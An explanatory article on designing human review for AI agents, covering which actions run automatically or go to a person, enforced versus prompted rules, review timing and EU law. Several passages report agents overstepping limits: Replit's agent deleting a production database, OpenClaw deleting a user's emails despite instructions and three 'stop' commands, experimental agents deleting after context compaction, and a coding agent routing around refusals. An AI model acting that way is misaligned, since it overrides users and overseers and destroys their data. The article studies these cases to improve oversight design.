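# Human Review in Autonomous AI Agents: Deciding Which Actions Run Automatically and Which Go to a Person

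## Human review as a planned part of an agent's decisions

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions through other software, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and paying refunds. It chooses each step based on the result of the last instead of following a sequence written beforehand. In human review, a person examines what the agent plans, does or has done, and can change or stop it. Checking every action would remove most of the benefit of having an agent, but without any checks a company would learn about mistakes from its customers. Somebody therefore has to draw a boundary, which is a set of rules for which actions run automatically and which go to a person. Escalation means passing an action to a person instead of carrying it out.

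### The agent's cycle and where it can pause

Most agents run the same loop, which Zhu and Cai (2026) describe in their review of the field, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. The model proposes a step, software carries it out with a tool, and the model takes the result into account when proposing the next step. The model itself only produces text. A layer of ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, holds the passwords, lists the tools the model may use, and executes the calls the model proposes.

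Suppose a customer asks a support agent for a refund. The model writes a structured request to refund $60 for the order. The harness checks the request and calls the payment system with the company's credentials. The payment system returns a confirmation, the harness adds it to the model's next input, and the model proposes a message telling the customer the money is on its way.

When a model proposes a payment, no money has moved yet. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the action a model selects from the permission the system finally exercises. The natural place for a pause is between the two, since the harness can hold a proposal whether or not the model flags it for checking. A designer can also pause earlier, so that a person approves the whole plan, or later, so that a person checks a result before the agent builds on it. Some pauses need no approval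 software. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of public templates for the automation tool n8n, separates workflows that send an email from workflows that save it as a draft for a person to send.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause fairly exactly. The harness suspends the agent, registers a pending request with a named authority, notifies that authority, and resumes the agent only when an answer arrives. Taken literally, this leaves the agent waiting forever if no one answers, so somebody has to add a time limit and decide what happens when it expires.

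The chiefmartec newsletter article *not all humans in the loop are equal* defines three roles for the human reviewer. With a human in the loop, the agent stops and waits for a decision. With a human on the loop, the agent keeps running while a person watches and can step in, so its actions go ahead even when that person is away. Humans after the loop audit the outcomes and look for patterns of failure.

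People use "in the loop" loosely, partly because the phrase comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three. In aviation the person was there to prevent harm, in debates over autonomous weapons to authorise a grave act, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. A user who clicks "approve" on an agent's request may now be doing all three, probably without knowing that they are supplying training feedback.

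### Two errors

If the boundary between automatic and reviewed actions is in the wrong place, a bad action may run without review and destroy or give away something of value. A good action may also wait for a person who did not need to see it. This takes up the reviewer's time and frustrates the customer, and the reviewer sometimes wrongly refuses the action.

Escalating more actions gives up some of the second to reduce the first, though at a worse rate than designers might hope, because an escalated bad action still runs if the reviewer approves it. Let *e* be the share of bad actions that the boundary escalates, and *d* the detection rate, which is the share of those that the reviewer stops. Then

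share of bad actions that run = 1 − (*e* × *d*).

In a hypothetical refund system, if an agent escalates 80% of bad refunds and the reviewer stops 70% of those, 44% of bad refunds still go out. Escalating every refund would reduce that to 30%, provided the reviewer remains as accurate with the longer queue. If the extra requests lower the reviewer's detection rate to 50%, half of the bad refunds go out, which is worse than before. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) similarly argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that constant approval leads to habit, fatigue and superficial consent, so what matters is where the checkpoints are placed.

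### Review as a fallback and review as a plan

In many systems, the person is a fallback who receives whatever the agent could not finish. With planned review, the designer decides in advance what goes to a person, what signal triggers the handoff, what information comes with it, who receives it, and what happens if nobody answers. Here is the refund agent built both ways, again with invented figures.

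| | Fallback | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to a person | Conversations the agent cannot finish | Refunds above $200, or to a card other than the one that paid |
| Signal | The agent gives up, or the customer demands a human | The amount and the card, which the harness reads from the order record |
| Information | The chat transcript | The amount, the order history, the refund rule that applies and the agent's reason |
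| Who decides | The next free support worker | The refunds supervisor on shift |
| If nobody answers | The conversation sits in a queue | After four hours the request goes to a deputy, and the refund stays unpaid until someone decides |

A fraudster who has taken over a customer's account might persuade the agent to send $900 to a new card. The fallback build would pay, because the agent met no difficulty and so referred nothing to a person. Support staff would meanwhile be handling conversations that had already gone wrong. The planned build would hold the payment for two separate reasons, neither of which depends on the agent suspecting anything. A fallback only catches failures that the agent or the customer notices, so it can miss an expensive mistake that the agent makes without difficulty.

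*RecSys Factory* (2026) provides a little evidence of this from practice. It describes agents that diagnose and adjust an industrial recommender system. Each diagnosis and drafted change goes onto a card in the company's messaging tool, and the system records it there before an operator's judgement takes effect. The paper describes this step as "not fallback" and gives two reasons for keeping it. Some of the model's diagnoses were internally coherent but broke business rules that the agent could not see. Operators also sometimes based decisions on information that nobody had written down for the agent, such as a coming campaign or a regulatory freeze. In neither situation would the agent have had reason to ask for help. The pilot was small, with sixteen runs over eight days on test users, and it did not measure how well the operators judged.

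Some consumer products also use planned handovers. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, described a demonstration of Operator, an early OpenAI agent that booked tables and bought concert tickets. When a site required a password or payment details, Operator handed the controls to the user. It could presumably have entered a card number itself, so the handover appears to have been a design choice.

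*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting a plan for human review with the decision that turns proposed work into an outside effect, such as merging code, publishing a page or contacting a customer. The designer names the person or role that owns the decision, lists the claims the owner must establish before approving, and attaches to each claim something that could prove it false, such as a test result. An explanation from the agent counts as evidence only if it makes one of those checks possible. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, divide the plan into when a person steps in, who that person is, what they do (approve, correct or only observe) and where the request reaches them. They propose handling all of this in one shared service, arguing that approval rules scattered across many applications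 become inconsistent. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, write the pauses for human review into the application's specification, alongside its agents, tools and data sources.

For the "when", *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a compact rule. Escalate if any one of these holds:

- the estimated chance of success is below a set level;
- the action is on a list of irreversible actions;
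- the cost is above the agent's spending limit.

Only the first condition depends on a trustworthy estimate of the agent's reliability. The other two work even when the agent is confidently wrong, as long as someone has set the list and the limit carefully.

Published descriptions of agents seldom go into this much detail. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers, and found that 40 clearly described how the agent reaches its tools and 37 clearly described how the system records what it does. Only 6 made clear where the checkpoints are, and only 2 explained clearly how anyone recovers from a wrong action. They chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and a company may have good checkpoints that it never describes. Still, a buyer comparing two agents' checkpoints will usually have to ask the vendors about them.

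### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is the origin of a ten-level scale, still used in the field, for dividing decisions between people and machines. The report covers remotely operated undersea vehicles, where a person gives instructions and a computer on the vehicle does part of the work by itself. At level one, the person does everything. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person stops it in time, and at level seven, it acts and then informs the person. These three levels correspond roughly to in the loop, on the loop and after the loop. At level ten, the computer decides for itself whether to act and whether to tell the person.

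In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowed each stage its own level of automation. The refund agent could look up orders and work out what the policy allows without supervision, but still need a person to approve the payment. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly treats the autonomy of present-day agents as a setting that operators can adjust for each task, tool and company policy.

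Researchers also hoped that intermediate levels of automation would keep people alert, on the theory that operators who still do part of the job understand the situation better. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment based on this idea, which compared various levels of automation in a simulated control task.

### Bainbridge's ironies

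The best-known warning about fallback design is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator usually still has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes people less fit to do both.

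Taking over a process requires skill, which fades without use, and faults require more skill than normal operation because they are unusual. The person taking over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to step in during a fault doesn't have that time.

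Watching is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the operator is expected to spot wrong decisions by a computer that the company installed because it decides better than the operator, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

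Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, and add that long use of such systems may wear down the critical thinking that oversight requires. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots and writing tools. The analogy between agents and industrial plants is also imperfect, and one difference is encouraging, because a refund, unlike a chemical reaction, can be put on hold while a person thinks. Bainbridge thought manual intervention was workable where a process can be left alone for several minutes, and observed that people free of time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". A planned pause gives reviewers that time, and a well-prepared request gives them some of the context that plant operators had to arrive early to get. Neither gives them any practice. If the agent handles every easy refund, the reviewer sees only the strange ones and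 slowly forgets what a normal one looks like.

### Whether review is temporary

Some engineers think human review is a passing stage. The personal blog post *Autonomy Begins Where Human-in-the-Loop Ends* argues that people are the bottleneck and that future systems will correct themselves. Cheng and Cheng take a milder view. They expect people to intervene less as agents become more reliable, and suggest that when people keep approving similar actions, those actions may be safe to automate.

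This view has some support, because human reviewers are not very good. In an article on Amazon's doubts about human oversight of AI, The Next Web (2026) quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, as saying that people are "not terribly consistent" and that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". Reviewers also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A reviewer who misses most bad actions adds delay and makes others falsely confident that those actions will be caught.

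A model's error rate affects how much supervision is worth paying for, although Yoon (2026), in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, argues that the right amount depends only on the task: how easy the work is to check and how easy a mistake is to undo. A model that errs a tenth as often loses about a tenth as much money on the same refunds, and at some point the supervisor's salary exceeds the losses that supervision prevents. But two of the reasons for review do not weaken as models improve. An agent cannot apply a rule that nobody has told it about, however capable it is. And Bainbridge expected people to stay involved for reasons other than efficiency, including that the public will not accept high-risk systems without human involvement.

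Evidence could settle much of the disagreement over whether human review is temporary, one class of action at a time. The most useful record would list every action that reviewers stopped and the reason. Some stops correct a mistake in the agent's reasoning, and a better model should make those disappear. Others depend on a fact that the agent could not see, which the company may be able to supply. A third group involves decisions that law or policy reserves for a person, and a better model would not remove the need for these stops. If all the stops in a class are of the first kind and they dwindle with each new model, review of that class was temporary.

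A long run of approvals is weaker evidence than Cheng and Cheng suggest, because approvals from a careful reviewer look the same in the log as approvals from one who has stopped reading. To tell them apart, a company needs seeded errors, which are known bad actions placed in the queue to see whether the reviewer stops them, and set up to do no harm if approved. Even 300 correct refunds in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with one bad refund in every hundred. Where the stakes are low, a company can also measure the effect of review directly by letting a random share of escalated actions through without it and comparing the losses.

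Zhu and Cai propose widening an agent's scope only where evidence supports it, including evidence that the system detects failures and recovers safely. The refund company could raise its limit from $200 to $300 for a randomly chosen half of its customers, keep it at $200 for the other half, and count the wrong payments in each group after three months.

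## Actions that need a person whatever the agent's confidence

The refund company's $200 limit covers only one action. A support agent can take many others, and the designer needs a rule for each before considering the agent's confidence. Some actions need a person even when the agent is almost certainly right, so the designer can't identify them from a confidence score.

### Listing the actions

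The designer starts with the harness's list of tools, since the agent can act only through them. One tool often covers actions with very different consequences, so the designer splits it into separate entries based on its inputs. For example, "Issue refund" becomes at least three entries: a small refund to the card used for the purchase, a large refund to that card, and a refund to any other card.

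Some tools are too general to split. An agent with a command line can do anything its user account can do. Agents that operate a screen pose a similar difficulty. In OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers of such agents, the model works from screenshots and proposes mouse clicks and keystrokes. A click request contains little more than a screen position, so the harness cannot determine from it whether the button opens a menu or completes a purchase. For tools like these, the designer can restrict the agent's access, for example to certain websites, accounts or folders. OpenAI recommends allowing a fixed list of sites and actions and blocking everything else.

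The list also needs a default for actions that nobody thought of. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons. They traced every public incident in their collection to products that allow everything the user has not forbidden. One such product was Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025. Incidents that reach the news are not a fair sample, but the fact that nobody has considered an action is reason enough to hold it for a person.

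### Criteria for sorting

The designer then asks whether someone can undo the action, and whether anyone would notice in time to do so. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a test of the Operator agent on 100 everyday tasks, before OpenAI added safeguards. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. OpenAI judged the other five irreversible to some degree or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order, and a reminder to take medication set for the wrong date. A user can correct the reminder in seconds, but only if they notice the wrong date. Designers can sometimes make an action easier to undo, for example by having the harness hold each email for ten minutes or move files to the trash instead of erasing them.

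Designers should judge how much an action can affect by its worst case. If most refunds are around $60 but the tool accepts any amount, they should judge the tool by the largest payment it could make, or cap the amount. The number of records matters too, since the same command may delete one email or empty a mailbox, depending on the search term. Designers who cap each action should also cap the total, because fifty refunds of $190 come to $9,500.

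An action is authorised only if someone entitled to make the decision has made it. OpenAI's guide counts only direct instructions from the user as permission. Text in web pages, emails, documents and tool results does not count, even when it looks urgent or is presented as overriding the rules. A customer using a support agent has authority over their own order but not over the company's money, so the company has to authorise any use of that money itself, through a standing rule or a person's approval.

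Some actions affect third parties who never chose to deal with the agent and may not know it exists. They cannot cancel a request they did not make, and no one can retrieve personal information once a stranger has read it. OpenAI treats typing sensitive data into a web form as sending it, presumably because a page can capture what someone types before they submit the form.

The last criterion is the law, which gives people a right to human involvement in certain decisions. A company cannot deny them that right in order to act faster.

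Each action should get the strictest treatment that any one criterion requires. Averaging the criteria into a risk score would let a low price offset the fact that an action is permanent or that nobody authorised it.

### Why confidence cannot replace authorisation

A confidence signal estimates whether an action will turn out right, not whether the agent has the authority to take it. The agent may be 99% sure that a customer is owed $900, and it may be correct, but the company has given that decision to the refunds supervisor, so the supervisor must still make it.

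Fraud can increase an agent's confidence in an action that nobody has authorised. For example, a customer might falsely write that a supervisor has already approved a payment by phone. If the agent treats the claim as true, its confidence in making the payment will probably rise.

Rare actions, which often have the largest consequences, also leave too little evidence to trust a high score. By the same calculation as for the 300 correct refunds, if all 20 account closures in a year were justified, the true error rate could still be 14%.

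These actions still need a person's approval even if an agent can learn to predict what its user would authorise. Wang, Li and Tian cite a system called AutoPermissions, which predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. They suggest using such predictions to draft rules that a person then edits, which seems sensible. If the system replaced asking, it would be wrong about one time in seven. A better model would make fewer errors, but it would still lack any information that nobody had given it.

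But a person can authorise an action beforehand instead of approving it each time. Someone who asks an agent to book a table has authorised it to open the restaurant's website, and a company that lets its agent issue small refunds automatically has authorised those refunds as a class.

### The refund agent's actions, sorted

The table sorts ten actions of the refund agent into four groups. "Run" means the action goes ahead and appears only in the log. "Run and notify" means it goes ahead and a named member of staff gets a message. "Ask" means the action waits until a person decides, and "never" means the harness gives the agent no way to do it.

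| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | Run | It changes nothing and shows the agent only that customer's record |
| Refund up to $200 to the card that paid | Run | The company has authorised these as a class, and the cap limits the loss |
| Give $10 of store credit | Run and notify | Staff can cancel unspent credit, and should see if the agent becomes too generous |
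| Cancel an order that has not shipped | Run and notify | The customer asked for it, and staff can reinstate the order that day |
| Refund more than $200 | Ask | The loss is larger, and the decision belongs to the refunds supervisor |
| Refund any amount to another card | Ask | The card may belong to a thief, and the money is hard to recover |
| Send a customer's complaint to the courier | Ask | It passes personal information to a third party and speaks for the company |
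| Close an account for suspected fraud | Ask | It may seriously affect someone who did not request it, and the law may give them a right to a person |
| Raise its own refund limit | Never | The agent would be moving its own boundary |
| Export customers' card details | Never | No refund requires it, and nobody could undo a leak |

The small refund runs automatically, even though the company would struggle to get the money back, because it has a cap and a standing authorisation. Another company might reasonably put it under "run and notify" for the first month.

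Confidence signals can make this table stricter later. For example, the harness can send a $150 refund to a person if the agent seems unsure about it. But the agent's confidence in a particular case should not change an action from "ask" to "run". Only a person who owns the rule should do that, by changing the rule for the whole class of actions.

### Published schemes

OpenAI sorted Operator's tasks and actions by how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse it, and then chose among three safeguards. Operator asked for confirmation before steps such as completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. On sensitive sites, such as email services, it ran in a "watch mode" that required the user's supervision and paused when the user became inactive or left the page. It refused some tasks, including banking transactions and share trading.

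The confirmations depended on the model recognising that an action was risky. On a set of 607 tasks, it asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, and on a separate set it refused 94% of the tasks it should have refused. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%, which looks optimistic. If 92% of bad actions reach the user, the user has to stop about 98% of those to cut the risk by 90%. If the user stops only 70% of them, the detection rate assumed earlier for the refund reviewer, 36% of bad actions would still run.

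OpenAI's estimate would be easier to accept if most of the confirmations the model skipped were for trivial actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers Operator's successor, offers some support for this. That agent asked for confirmation 91% of the time overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and 100% of the time before completing financial transactions or editing permissions on documents. It was less reliable at refusing high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, turning down 89% of them, compared with 98% for a later version of Operator. An 89% refusal rate is poor for an action in the "never" group, and withholding the password would work better than more training.

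OpenAI's 2026 *Computer use* guide has a different set of levels. The user must take over for the final step of changing a password and for bypassing a browser's security warning. The agent must always ask immediately before deleting data, sending a message, confirming a payment, installing software or changing who has access to an account. For milder actions, including renaming files, uploading them and logging in to a site the user named, explicit permission in the original request is enough. Deleting a file therefore needs a fresh confirmation even if the user asked for the deletion at the start, which gives the user a chance to check that the agent has the right file.

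Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a simpler scheme in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run while the operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. Taken literally, this would send a two-dollar refund to a person, since the company cannot easily take the money back. The scheme also has no tier for actions the agent may never take. Its strength is enforcement, because AWS tells developers to write the tiers as policies that a gateway checks before the agent can act.

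Most of the 21 products in the survey by Wang, Li and Tian now ask for approval: 15 request it while the agent is working. In addition, 16 let someone limit what the agent can reach, and 14 let someone write rules for it. Products differ in what triggers a request. Some ask before every command, and some only when the agent tries to leave a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. Others check for dangerous patterns or follow the user's settings. In Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, users can mark which commands to allow, deny or ask about. Microsoft's Agent Framework can also send a decision to a person when the agent's confidence falls.

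Many of these products offer an "always allow" button, so one click by somebody in the middle of other work can permanently move an action from "ask" to "run". The survey found that permissions in most products grow during use and that users rarely reduce them. A company that has sorted its actions carefully should probably disable the button for anything in the "ask" group.

Many companies have independently settled on human approval, which Wang, Li and Tian take as evidence that people contribute something automated checks cannot. They may be right, but approval prompts are also easy to build and shift some of the blame for a mistake onto the user. Companies could have adopted them for those reasons, so their popularity is not evidence that they catch mistakes.

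### Rules in software and rules in the prompt

A list of which actions need a person has an effect only if something makes the agent follow it. An enforced rule is code outside the model, such as a check in the payment system that rejects a $900 refund without an attached approval. A prompted rule is a sentence in the model's instructions, such as "ask before refunding more than $200". The model will usually comply with a prompted rule, but nothing stops the payment if it doesn't.

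In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works at Meta, after she had told it to wait for her approval. In posts on X, reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary because the model can only take in so much text. By her account, the summary left out her instruction.

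Yue also posted a screenshot showing that between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop. It kept issuing commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option". She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The model received her messages only as text, and evidently nothing in the software halted the agent when she typed "stop".

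This is one user's diagnosis of one failure, but an experiment modelled on it gave a similar result. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told. They ran the task 20 times and, after compaction, continued each run separately with each of five messages, such as "continue", none of which authorised a deletion. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

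In the same experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 out of 100 sessions when the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, so losing the rule during compaction was only part of the problem. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small open-weight model, and stronger models may well follow the rule more often.

Compaction seems especially likely to drop this kind of rule. Across several summarising methods and types of conversation, the same team found that, on average, only 17% of the constraints they had inserted survived. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between users and coding agents and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. A summary written to keep the task moving will naturally preserve the goal, but it may omit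 a rule about waiting for approval because that rule isn't part of the goal.

In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, storing the constraints separately and adding them back after each summary raised their survival rate above 90%, and the model then complied in 93% to 96% of cases. This large improvement is worth having for rules about style or working method, but it still leaves too many failures for actions like deleting someone's mail.

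Enforcing Yue's rule would have meant giving OpenClaw permission to read the mailbox but not to change it. Restricting a "delete email" tool might not have been enough, because the screenshot shows the agent working through a command line, where it could have found another way to delete messages. The restriction has to apply to the credentials. OpenAI now tells developers to apply permissions in the function or server that carries out an action, before the action runs.

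However, software can only enforce what it can measure. It can compare an amount with $200, but it cannot easily decide whether a reply is fair to the customer. Wang, Li and Tian give the example of deleting temporary files, which may be safe in one project and destructive in another. Their survey found that ordinary users tend to write rules in plain language and rely on the model to follow them, while developers and administrators have access to stronger controls, so the people least able to spot a failure often have the weakest protection. It is reasonable to put every "ask" and "never" rule into software and leave matters of judgement and tone to the prompt. If software cannot recognise a risky action precisely, it can hold a wider class of actions for review, such as every message to anyone other than the customer.

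### What EU law requires

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

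The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement. A decision about a $60 refund would rarely be significant enough to qualify, but closing the account of a trader who makes a living from sales through the site might be. That is one reason to put account closures in the "ask" group.

A person who approves everything does not satisfy Article 22. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an agent that only makes recommendations may fall under the article if staff nearly always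 follow them.

The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, because it appeared to remove those changes. The Council was still negotiating in May 2026, when its presidency circulated a revised text. The existing article applies unless an amendment takes effect.

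Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, but it does not require a person to approve each action. Annex III of the Act lists many high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, access to public benefits, policing and border control. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

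These duties do not apply yet. They were due to cover the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, came into force just before the deadline and postponed them. The new date for those uses is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, a bank whose agent rejects loan applications in the EU must already comply with Article 22 of the GDPR and has a year to prepare for Article 14.

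## Reviewing before, during or after the action

An action in the "ask" group waits for a person just before it runs. A person can also review the work earlier or later, and on a long task the timing determines which mistakes they can still correct. Suppose the refund company recalls a faulty $60 kettle and tells its agent to find all 400 buyers, email them and refund them. Staff could approve the agent's plan, approve each email and refund, watch the agent work, answer its questions, or check the results afterwards. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five roles for an agent's user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. One person could hold several of these roles during the recall.

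### Approving the plan

A plan shows how the agent understood the task. If the agent mistakenly intends to refund buyers of every kettle the brand makes, a reviewer can see that in one line of the plan, whereas each resulting refund would look normal on its own. Plan review catches misread goals, missing constraints and poor methods before the agent acts on them. It requires one careful reading, plus the time to spell out details that seem obvious to a person.

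Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Many drafted plans with their agents to avoid repairs later, though they did not always know how much detail an agent needed. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), one developer describes agents that run "for days without interruption" on a well-structured plan, but this account covers only plans that worked.

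Plan review comes too early to catch mistakes in carrying out the plan. Several of Dhanorkar's interviewees still treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, and checked it instead of the work. This is risky even when the agent lists its steps as it goes. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use three agents. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the step an agent listed and the step it took. In one travel booking, the agent listed July 4th but the screen showed July 9th.

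A company can reduce this risk by turning the approved plan into a limit that the harness enforces. In the recall, the reviewer would approve a list of 400 order numbers, and the harness would reject a refund for any other order.

### Approving each action

A reviewer who approves single actions decides on each one at the last moment when the harness can still prevent it. They see the actual address, amount and card, so they can catch a wrong value even if the plan was sound.

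The time spent on approvals grows with the number of actions. The recall would produce 800 requests, which would take more than three hours at 15 seconds each. A developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that approving requests defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Reviewers may also stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts.

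By this stage, a reviewer is usually too late to catch a mistake in the goal, because each of the 400 refunds looks correct on its own. A refusal also blocks only one action, and the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. Another of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with the work. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent's new method complied with the refusals.

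### Watching the agent work

A person who watches an agent work can notice problems that can't be seen in any single request, such as the same customer receiving five emails. Watching doesn't delay the agent, but it requires the person's attention for the whole task. It fails when an action finishes before the person can react, as with a payment that may take only a second. Even someone who reacts in time needs a control that stops the harness, which Summer Yue didn't have when her agent was deleting her email.

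In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested live supervision on manipulative web pages. They built 16 shopping, social media and video tasks, each containing one trick, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings. They could pause a recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip it to signal disagreement. Nobody told them beforehand that the study was about manipulation.

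Participants generally avoided more tricks when supervising an agent than when working alone. Avoidance rose for ten of the 16 tricks, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. Tang and colleagues report that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but that figure includes the four ties. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for pre-ticked boxes and from 45% to 82% for confusingly worded questions. Only about eleven people encountered each trick in each condition, so some of the changes reflect a single person's result.

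Much of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, so they avoided tricks they had not noticed. They focused on what the agent was doing and reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. "I did not even see other ones," one said. Magentic-UI is a research interface meant to give supervisors a better view by letting them inspect an agent's steps.

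Tang and colleagues compared supervisors with people working alone, so their experiment does not show how much a supervisor adds to the agent. Operator's unsupervised runs, from an earlier part of the study, suggest it may not be much. Operator avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five, but supervisors had their lowest avoidance rates on those five, between 25% and 82%. Participants may have been less careful than they would be at home, since the recordings involved no real money or personal data, but an agent that stops to ask still protects its user only if the user can see what is wrong.

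### Answering the agent's questions

Questions that the agent chooses to ask take little of the person's attention, because the person does nothing until one arrives. They also help expose gaps in the instructions. In the recall, the agent might ask whether to pay customers who have already returned the kettle. But an agent that is wrongly confident that it understands the task will not ask, and a question about a payment comes too late if the agent has already guessed and paid.

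In the developer survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a pause before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. A designer can enforce a pause before code changes in software, but a pause for ambiguous instructions depends largely on the model detecting the ambiguity. Respondents tended to want pauses where they had seen agents go wrong, which is sensible but leaves out failures they never noticed.

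Each question may also interrupt other work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption if they were fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes if they were doing architecture or security work. At 15 minutes each, four questions spread over a morning would take up an hour. An agent should therefore ask what it can at the start, while the person is still thinking about the task.

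### Checking finished work

Someone who reviews finished work can judge and test the whole result. After the recall, for example, staff can compare the number of refunds with the number of kettles sold. The agent also doesn't have to wait for approval. But mistakes must still be correctable when the reviewer finds them, and Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checkpoint after a payment, a sent message or a changed record comes too late for consent. A company can sometimes delay the final step, for instance by having the agent prepare refunds during the day and releasing them after a check in the evening.

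The amount of work can overwhelm the reviewer. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found an agent's code harder to review than their own. They also had to review it again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else. Many relied on test results instead, which works only if the tests cover what matters.

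Waiting until the end also lets an early mistake spoil the steps that follow. Zhou and colleagues built a mathematical model for deciding where to place checks along the way. If each step goes right with probability *p*, then *n* steps all go right with probability *p*ⁿ, so an agent that is 90% reliable at each step completes ten steps without a mistake 35% of the time. When a check finds a problem, the user finds and corrects the first wrong step since the previous check, and the agent redoes everything from there.

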